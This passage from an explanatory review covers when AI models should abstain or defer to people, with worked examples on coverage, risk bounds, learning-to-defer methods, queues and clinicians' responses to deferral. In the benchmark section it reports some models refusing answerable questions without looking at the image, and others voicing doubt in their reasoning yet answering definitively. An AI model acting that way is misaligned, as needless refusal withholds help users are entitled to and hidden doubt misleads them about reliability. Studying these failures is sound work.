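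Two models can be compared fairly only at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions each one answers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' paper, model A answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while model B answers 80% and gets 90% right. A gives fewer wrong answers and B gives more right ones, but this doesn't show which is better at abstaining, because B might also be 99% accurate if it answered only its most confident 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold until both models answered the same share of questions.

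At matched coverage, a model trained with the rewards above was wrong on 26.9% of its answers on average. The same starting model with a threshold on semantic entropy was wrong on 31.3%. Zhang and colleagues split such differences into two parts:

selective risk = r₀/c − G − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything and c is the coverage. D is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. G is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered.

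Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the system withholds 30 answers, of which 24 would have been wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If training also reduces those errors by five, 11 remain, or 16%.

D was 84.3% for trained abstention and 84.6% for the threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for a simpler threshold on average likelihood. Since the first two figures are almost the same, the trained model's advantage over the semantic entropy threshold came from answering better.

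That suggested training the model only for accuracy and then adding a threshold. With a probe as the score, this combination got 26.0% of its answers wrong at the same coverage. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, it had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The advantage came from the one reasoning model. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points worse on average.

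The stronger argument for a threshold is that it gives the deployer control over how often the model answers. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. A hospital that wanted the system to answer fewer questions could not rely on retraining it this way, but could raise a threshold in a minute. The models tested all had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered trivia-style questions, so much larger models may behave differently.

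### Getting a guarantee from held-out cases

A risk-coverage curve describes only the cases in the test set, so a bad threshold can look good by chance. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) formalized the trade-off between risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) then showed how to use a binomial upper bound to choose a threshold for a trained network so that its selective risk stays below a chosen ceiling with high probability.

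Suppose a deployer wants at most 2% of answers to be wrong. It fixes a threshold and runs the model on held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used to train the model or choose the threshold. The model answers 500 of them. If its true error rate were exactly 2%, it would make four errors or fewer 2.8% of the time, and five or fewer 6.5% of the time. A deployer willing to take a 5% risk of approving a bad threshold should therefore approve it after four errors but not after five, even though five errors in 500 is only 1%.

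In general, if the model makes k errors in m answers, the upper bound U is the error rate that satisfies:

P(Binomial(m, U) ≤ k) = δ

Here δ is the accepted risk of a false approval, and the threshold passes if U is no higher than the ceiling. With no errors, U = 1 − δ^(1/m), which is about 3/m when δ is 5%. Meeting a 2% ceiling at that δ therefore takes at least 149 answers without a mistake.

A small test can't show that a model's error rate is low. The endoscopy study also tested models on 73 patients with lesions of the larynx, and reported 100% accuracy for the quarter of patients on whom the models were most confident. That quarter is only about 18 patients, so the bound allows a true error rate of up to 15%.

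Trying several thresholds and keeping whichever passes makes a false approval more likely. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each has a δ of 0.5%, and a threshold with 500 answers passes only if at most two of them are wrong.

Conformal risk control limits the average loss instead. The loss must never rise as the threshold gets stricter, and selective risk breaks that rule, as the ten photographs showed. Wrong answers as a share of all cases, including declined ones, do follow the rule. If a threshold produces e wrong answers in n held-out cases, the deployer picks the lowest threshold for which:

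(e + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

A limit α of 2% allows up to 19 wrong answers in 999 held-out cases. If the system answers only half of all cases, though, errors on 2% of all cases are 4% of the answers people receive. The limit also holds only on average over the held-out sets a deployer might have drawn, so a particular set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds it. The binomial bound suits a deployer that wants high confidence in the one threshold it will use.

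Other conformal methods guarantee that a set of possible outcomes will usually contain the right one. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction*, found this unhelpful when there are only two outcomes, because the set for an uncertain trial is "success or failure", which gives the sponsor no information. Their system abstains on such trials instead.

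### When the population changes

Both guarantees assume that future cases come from the same population as the held-out ones, and neither holds for each group of patients separately. The binomial bound uses the number of errors among held-out cases that scored above the threshold. If a new clinic uses a different camera, predictions that score 0.95 may be wrong more often than before, and the old count would not reflect that.

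The difference can be large, as in the endoscopy study. When the researchers split the images at random, so that the training and test images were alike, the model made no errors on the quarter of test images it was most confident about. With no errors in about 338 images, the binomial bound puts the error rate below 0.9%. On images of unfamiliar resolutions, the error rate in the most confident quarter was 14.8%.

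The researchers trained separate networks for the two tests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of applying one threshold in a new setting. The networks tested on unfamiliar resolutions learned from only 837 images, which must explain some of the drop. In Moon's trivia experiment, a threshold calibrated on one set of questions also did badly on another, which suggests that language models have a similar problem.

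Recalibration partly fixes the problem. The researchers used some images at the new resolutions to rescale the model's probabilities, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 percentage points to 4. A confidence of 0.95 then means roughly a 95% chance of being correct, and a system with that threshold will decline more cases. But, as in the ten-photograph example, rescaling leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

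A deployer should therefore repeat the binomial test on its own recent cases before relying on a supplier's threshold. For a 2% ceiling, people need to check at least 149 answers, and more if they find any errors.

### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered as asked, however capable the model is. *AbstentionBench* opens with the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of such questions, including ones with false premises, missing information and answers that have gone out of date. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

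AbstentionBench tested 20 models of the GPT-4o generation in 2025. Recall, the share of questions a model should decline that it did decline, ranged from nearly perfect on questions about things nobody knows to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway.

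Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, published newer scores for three models from late 2025, using one dataset for each type of question. The table gives their recall:

| Why the question has no definite answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Unclear what is being asked | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Answer may have changed since training | 73% | 36% | 20% |
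| Missing information in a maths problem | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Matter of opinion | 86% | 93% | 100% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because Pan and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model has a recall on false premises of 47% in their main results and 52% in this comparison. But the gap on outdated answers is too large to dismiss, and it matters to anyone who asks a model about current law or drug guidance.

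More recent models have been scored on other tests, such as *EarthRecord* (2026), which asks about satellite images. On questions with insufficient evidence, GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, so the two are nearly equal on recall alone. But on answerable questions that required recognising something in an image, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of runs, usually without opening an image, and Opus 5.5 in 4%.

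*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then replaced the right option with a wrong one. When the right option was present, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. Some abstentions may have been sensible even when the right option was present, since a model may not know which option is right. But the rates seem to depend more on how readily each model answers in general than on whether a right answer was available.

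More reasoning still doesn't reliably help models abstain when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures along with robot instructions that the models should have questioned, such as a request to fetch an object that wasn't there. In the GPT-5.4 family, higher reasoning effort made models abstain less often, and model size made little difference.

All these rates also depend on what counts as an abstention. Moon scored the same replies from one model two ways. A grader that judged each reply as a whole counted 20% as abstentions, while a rule that required an explicit declaration counted 1%. A buyer comparing published rates should check that the evaluators used the same definition.

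The newest models make fewer errors when they can abstain. When Artificial Analysis launched its knowledge test in November 2025, the best models had a net score just above zero. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The published figures imply that Fable got 68% of all questions right and 22% wrong, while Gemini got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable therefore answered about 90% of the questions with a selective risk of 24%, and Gemini answered about 63% with a selective risk of 7%. A buyer would need a risk-coverage curve for each model to know which makes fewer errors at the same coverage.

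## Deciding which cases go to a person when staff are limited

A risk-coverage curve describes only the model. When a person decides the cases the model declines, the result also depends on how often that person is right about them and how many they have time to review. Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so sending a person the cases with the lowest model confidence can waste their time or even add errors.

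### Comparing the model with the person

To make the fewest errors overall, the system should defer a case when the person is more likely to be right about it than the model:

P(person is right | x) > P(model is right | x)

Take two invented cases and compare this rule with an 80% confidence threshold:

| | Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Who decides under the threshold | Who decides under the deferral rule |
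|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 70% | 60% | Person | Model |
| Case B | 90% | 97% | Model | Person |

The threshold defers A to the person and keeps B for the model, so its expected accuracy is the average of 60% and 90%, or 75%. The deferral rule keeps A and defers B, which raises expected accuracy to 83.5%. The threshold is also less accurate than the model alone (80%) or the person alone (78.5%).

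A threshold works well if the person is equally accurate on every case. If that accuracy is 95%, the model should defer whenever its confidence is below 95%, which is Chow's rule again. A threshold works less well when people, like models, are better at some cases than others.

Reviews also cost money. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the person has to be more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the model to justify the review. Case B meets this threshold, with a gap of 7 points. If staff have time for only some of the cases that meet it, they should start with the largest gaps. Suppose a third case, C, has a model accuracy of 50% and a human accuracy of 52%. With time for one review, choosing by confidence would mean reviewing C and gaining 2 points, while choosing by the gap would mean reviewing B and gaining 7.

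### Learning the rule from past decisions

Developers have to estimate these probabilities from records of the person's past decisions. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" for this. Its training method penalizes the system for the model's errors on cases the model answers and for the person's errors on the rest. In the paper's example, a model is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. An ordinary confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

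Training a model to minimize the number of errors directly is impractical because a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count doesn't indicate how to adjust the model. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) therefore proposes a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimize and leads to the same decisions.

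They treat "defer" as one more option beside the possible answers. The network gives every option a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares q that add up to 1. For a training case with right answer y, on which the person answered m, the loss is:

L = −log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer)

The bracket [m = y] equals 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term falls as the right answer's share grows. The second term, which counts only when the person was right, falls as the share for "defer" grows. In use, the system defers when "defer" has the largest share.

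With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing this loss gives:

q(k) = P(answer k is right) / (1 + e)

q(defer) = e / (1 + e)

Here e is the person's chance of being right. Both shares have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing the best answer's chance of being right with e. In case B, the best answer's share is 0.90/1.97 = 0.46 and the share for deferring is 0.97/1.97 = 0.49, so the system defers. In case A, the shares are 0.44 and 0.38, so the model answers.

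A developer could instead train the model alone, estimate the person's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the person is always right about the larger of two groups, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. Training the model alone produces a line that fits neither group well, whereas training it together with the deferral rule means it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person. However, the jointly trained model would be a poor substitute when the person is away.

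The first version of the method also gave bad estimates of the person's accuracy. Rearranging the formula above gives e = q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)), and training doesn't keep q(defer) below one half, so the estimate can exceed 100%. If q(defer) is 0.6, for example, the estimate is 150%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five kinds of image and 20% on five others. The estimate exceeded 100% on 39.4% of test images. They replaced the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each option. This cut the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy from 7.6 percentage points (with estimates above 100% capped at 100%) to 3.0, without reducing the system's overall accuracy.

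Cao, Mozannar and colleagues traced the fault to treating "defer" as just another answer (*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, 2023). Only one answer can be right, but the person can be right whichever answer that is. Their version keeps softmax for the answers and estimates the person's accuracy separately.

Both repairs matter most when staff are short. A system that only chooses between the model and the person can work with inaccurate estimates, as long as they still put the better of the two ahead. With too few staff, the system must also rank cases by the gap between the two, which requires an accurate estimate of each gap.

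*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends both losses to a choice among several people. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reports that minimizing several of these losses may not find a perfect rule even when the developer's family of models contains one.

### Adding deferral to a finished model

Hospitals usually can't retrain the diagnostic software they buy, because regulators or the manufacturer forbid changes. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that decides which cases to send to a clinician without changing the diagnostic model. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, such as from a biopsy. It uses these to estimate whether the clinician or the model does better at each score, given a chosen balance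 between missed disease and false alarms. It then sends new cases to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better, which are usually in the middle of the range.

A hospital may have very few cancers at any one score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The smoothing helped when there were few past cases to learn from, but made almost no difference when there were many. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say that a few hundred cases are typically enough.

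The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer. Two people there normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the usual readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
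| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

By deferring some cases to the usual readers, CoDoC matched or beat them on both kinds of error with a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% cut in false positives, although the rates in the table imply about 20%.

They also describe deferral to one reader as more accurate than the usual two-reader system. That claim is harder to accept, because deferral would miss about 13 more cancers in this group while raising about 100 fewer false alarms. With the invented costs used earlier (100 for a missed disease and 10 for a false alarm), the extra misses would add 1,300 to the total and the avoided false alarms would subtract 1,000. Whether the policy is still worthwhile would depend on the value of the roughly 50,000 reads it saves.

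CoDoC also decided when a radiologist should check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Bangladesh. It improved three of five commercial products, clearing between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points more of the people without the disease. The other two products were already much better than the radiologists. To see whether any rule based on those two products' scores could help, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves. This should overstate its benefit, yet it still gained almost nothing. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for reviewers. If even a rule trained on the test cases gains nothing, the hospital should look for better information for the reviewers or let the model decide.

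All these results come from old records, in which clinicians gave their opinions during ordinary work, without being told that a model had passed them the case. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggests that telling clinicians this can change what they decide.

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) object in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that CoDoC relies on the model whenever the model is confident, even when the decision is too serious to leave to it. They propose three routes: the model decides alone, the clinician decides alone, or the clinician decides after seeing the model's prediction. A confident "normal" result might be left to the model, while a confident "abnormal" result might go to a clinician who also sees the prediction.

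Part of this objection disappears if the system compares expected costs instead of error rates, since a small gain in accuracy can justify a review when an error would be terrible. Another part remains, because a patient's history can make a "normal" result doubtful, and a rule based only on the model's score can't pick out those patients. The clinic would need a separate rule that sends them to a clinician.

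### When there are few records of the expert's decisions

All of these methods need cases where both the correct answer and the person's answer are known, and most workplaces have few of them. If a radiologist was right on 18 of 20 cases of some type, the estimated accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, as large as the gap in case B. With 100 cases, the standard error is still 3 points.

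In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) share information between experts by training one model to predict, from a few of an expert's past decisions, whether that expert would be right on other images. They use these predictions in place of the missing records when they train the deferral rule. As the number of real examples per expert rose from as few as 20, the results quickly approached those from complete records.

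The experts were artificial, though. On the ten-class datasets, each was always right about eight kinds of image and always wrong about the other two, so 20 examples, two of each kind, are enough to show which kinds an expert gets wrong. A real radiologist's mistakes are less regular, and 20 examples would reveal much less about them.

Records can also be incomplete because information costs money. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a system to choose an expert and any extra information to buy for them, such as more details of a suspicious payment. The system picks the pair with the lowest expected error plus fees. Most training records show what happened with only some of the possible information, so the method relies on one reference expert whose unaided answer is available for every record. Suppose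 the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases. If another expert, given the extra details, is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference expert gets right and 60% of the cases the reference expert gets wrong, the other expert's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%.

Another approach is to learn while the system is in use. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the available experts change over time, and the system finds out only whether the option it chose was right, so it makes some choices at random to learn about the other options. Under the paper's assumptions, the average extra loss per case over the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero at a guaranteed rate. In general, it halves when the number of cases grows eightfold. But each random choice sends somebody to an option the system doesn't currently expect to be best, which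 a hospital would have to justify to its patients.

### What a queue does to the threshold

So far a review has had a fixed cost. In practice it also delays the cases behind it. Suppose one reviewer decides 10 cases an hour on average, cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (10 − arrivals per hour), in hours:

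| Arrivals per hour | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to a decision | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 10 hours |

At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit. If the model receives 100 cases an hour, raising deferrals from 9 to 9.5 an hour lowers coverage from 91% to 90.5%. That change is barely visible on a risk-coverage curve, but it doubles the time people wait.

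Most of the delay from deferring another case falls on other people. At 9 arrivals an hour, one more deferred case adds about 10 hours of waiting in total, including one hour for that case. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it adds about 40 hours, including two for that case.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, build this into the deferral rule for a language model backed by human experts. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer, h the model's chance of being right at its current level of confidence, and M(b) the cost of adding one more case when b are already waiting. M(b) includes the review itself and all the future delay it causes. The system should defer when:

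W × (1 − h) > M(b)

This is the same as deferring when h is below 1 − M(b)/W. As the queue grows, M(b) rises and the threshold falls, so the model answers cases it would have deferred when the queue was shorter. In the paper's main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each step of waiting. At the reviewing speed used there, the threshold is at most about 69%, even when the queue is empty.

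The queue in these experiments holds at most eight cases. When it is full, the model has to answer every new case, even when its confidence is low. That may be tolerable for a homework helper, but a clinic would need another fallback for low-confidence cases, such as an appointment the next day.

The system also has to learn h as it goes, and it receives the correct answer only for cases a person has reviewed. If it treats a confidence level as reliable too early, it stops deferring those cases and gets no more reviews that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of h until enough reviews have come back.

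They tested the method on small models that answered each question 20 times, and used agreement between the answers as the confidence score. On medical exam questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the chance of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of their method.

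The experts in this work are always right, which overstates the value of deferring. If people make mistakes too, the left side of the rule should be W times the gap between the person's accuracy and the model's. For case B, the left side is then 0.07, below the review cost of 0.25, so the model should answer even when the reviewer is idle.

### Reviewers who tire or lose practice

A person's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A rule trained on their average accuracy would send the radiologists too few cases early in the morning and too many later.

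Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule depend on the time and on whether the person's recent decisions were right. They tested it on everyday images, using the accuracy of three real annotators whose performance had changed during a session. With simulated experts whose accuracy changed in the same way, accounting for time raised the system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

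Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent decisions lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A hospital could therefore get much of the gain from a simple timetable that sends fewer cases to people late in a shift. The timetable would also avoid the need for a running record of each person's mistakes, which the researchers warn managers could use to monitor staff.

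The gains may be smaller in practice. In a second test, on chest X-rays, the researchers took a pattern of tiredness from a study of radiologists and exaggerated it to make differences between the methods easier to see.

Tiredness passes, but people may also lose skill if they stop practising. Deferral makes this plausible because the model handles the routine cases and leaves people with the unusual ones. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without such software before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

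A fall of six percentage points in a few months is worrying, but the software may not be the cause. The study was observational, and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. A deferral system could also have a larger or smaller effect on skill, because it takes whole cases away from doctors, while this software helped them with examinations they were still doing themselves.

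If reviewers' skill does fall, a deferral rule trained on old records will overestimate their accuracy and send them cases that the model would handle better. Updating the rule fixes this, but reviewers then get fewer cases and even less practice. One precaution is to also give them a random sample of routine cases, which keeps them in practice and provides new records of their accuracy but leaves less time for deferred cases. A reviewer who spends one hour in ten on routine cases can decide only 9 deferred cases an hour on average. If 8.5 arrive an hour, each would then take an average of two hours to clear instead of 40 minutes.

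### Who pays for the reviewers and the delay

The deployer usually pays the reviewers, and the people whose cases are in the queue bear most of the delay. Saketos and colleagues add the expense of review and the burden of delay together, as if both fell on one party. A deployer that ignores the delay will defer too many cases, as it will if it ignores other harms to patients from a model's silence.

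A hospital that looks only at its own budget will also hire too few reviewers. Suppose 9.5 deferred cases arrive each hour, a reviewer costs £60 an hour, and each hour of delay costs a patient £4 in lost pay or worry. With one reviewer, an average of 19 patients are waiting or under review, and together they lose £76 an hour. With a second reviewer working from the same queue, the average time to a decision falls from two hours to about eight minutes, and the patients' loss falls to about £5 an hour. The second reviewer therefore saves patients about £71 an hour, which is more than the £60 the hospital pays.

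Deferring fewer cases to shorten the queue would also save the hospital money, but some patients would get wrong answers instead of delays. Whoever commissions the service could instead charge the hospital £4 for every hour a patient waits, which would make the second reviewer the cheaper choice for the hospital as well.

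## How people decide when the system gives no answer

Deferral rules trained on old records rely on people deciding as they did in those records, even when they know that a model has processed the case and given no answer. Experiments suggest that people sometimes decide differently.

### Following a wrong answer and trusting silence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system too readily. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it.

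Errors of commission can be very common. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

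Abstaining prevents errors of commission because it leaves people no answer to follow, but it may cause errors of omission instead. Some of the early evidence comes from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a human reader to check.

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 professional readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, along with the output of computer-aided detection (CAD) software. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, either by leaving the films unmarked or by marking only the wrong places. The readers recalled an average of 52% of the women with cancer. To check whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without the software. Those readers caught significantly more cancers,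 and the difference was largest for the cancers the software had missed.

The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Differences in skill may explain part of the gap, although the group with the software included twice as many radiologists, which should have helped it. The readers had also used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of cancers, and nobody told them that it missed two thirds in this one.

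An unmarked mammogram isn't strictly a declined case, because it means the software found nothing, and relying on that is partly reasonable. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked non-experts to look for simulated cancers in 300 mammograms, 10% of which contained one. In two of their four experiments, a message beside some images warned of a possible cancer. About 5% of the images without a warning contained a cancer (10 of 190), compared with 18% of the images with a warning. An image without a warning was therefore half as likely as the average image to contain a cancer, and a reader who searched it less carefully was responding to real information. Across the four experiments, people missed fewer cancers when the warning was definite ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely") and the software showed nothing on the other images instead of declaring them clear.

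The lack of an answer means something else when a system abstains because it is unsure. In the earlier screening example, the patients the model declines to classify are much more likely to be ill than those it labels healthy, so treating no answer as an all-clear would be a serious mistake. With the sepsis model COMPOSER, by contrast, "indeterminate" was more common among patients without sepsis. Users can't know what a missing answer means unless somebody explains when the system abstains.

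### What clinicians did when the model deferred

Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of them in hospital medicine. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, drawn from the records of 45 patients, and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. Everyone judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's scores and 134 to see a version that replaced misleading scores with the message "the model defers to you".

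These are the results for the conditions on which the model was usually wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The difference between 62% and 55% accuracy could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this illness.

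They offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention. If the model shows a high score for heart failure and withholds the one for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily. An experiment that withheld all three scores could help distinguish between these explanations. If missed treatments then fell back to 31%, the visible scores would be the more likely cause.

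Clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they had no AI (1.17). That fits a third possibility, that the message made them less sure of themselves, so they held back treatment.

Experience with similar tools may help clinicians when a model defers. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the model deferred. Among the 78 who had, they rose from 35% to 37%. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians. Among all physicians, missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points when the model deferred, about the same increase as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so professional training probably doesn't explain the gap.

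The study's design probably makes withholding look better than it would in practice. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, and only about one in ten of the withheld scores was right. A hospital's system would have to guess which scores were wrong from its own confidence, so it would withhold many more useful scores and show some wrong ones.

The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could have affected the comparison with them. But tiredness alone would not easily explain why clinicians missed more treatments while giving about as many unneeded ones. The clinicians completed the cases in an online survey of about 20 minutes, with no patient in front of them.

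If the effect is real, it adds to the cost of silence. Suppose 40% of declined patients need a treatment, and the message raises the share of them who miss it from 31% to 42%. That is 4.4 extra missed treatments per 100 declined cases. If each missed treatment costs 100, the message adds 4.4 on average to the cost of a declined case, raising the cost of silence from the earlier figure of 5 to 9.4. With the cost of an error still at 100, the model should then answer whenever its chance of error is below 9.4% instead of 5%. Improving the message would be better than accepting those extra errors.

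### Telling people that the model deferred

An earlier experiment was more encouraging about announcing a deferral. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that a model had deferred, with a different message on each quarter of them:

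| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The model deferred, but here is its prediction | about 59% |

The approximate figures are based on averages in the paper. Telling people that the model had deferred improved their accuracy, and showing them its prediction reduced it. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew the case was difficult for the model, but did not measure how long people took.

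Half of the predictions were wrong. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the model had got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on the others. People tended to have more trouble with the photographs the model got wrong. On those it got right, many people would have given the same answer anyway, so seeing the prediction helped less.

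The difference in tasks may explain why the deferral message helped here but seemed to cause harm in the hospital cases. The volunteers had one question to answer and no other scores to distract them. The paper doesn't report missed animals separately from false sightings, so misses could have risen even as overall accuracy improved. A hospital should give more weight to the clinicians' results, especially if its system can show some scores and withhold others. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would carry over to other data or to people with different expertise.

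### How silence affects the next piece of advice

An AI's abstentions can also change how people treat the answers it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied 455 people making eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. For each decision, they gave an answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the middle four decisions and displayed "No advice available," while the other group received advice every time. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

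The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest switched 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it never had. Everyone else switched 68.1% of the time if it had sometimes abstained and 73.4% if it never had, a difference that could be due to chance. How people responded to abstention depended on how skilled they felt, and the accuracy of their first answers did not predict it.

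Abstention seems to have stopped confident people from losing interest in the advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those who had sometimes received no advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing constant advice. Confident people did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But the researchers estimate that the lower effort accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points' difference in acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

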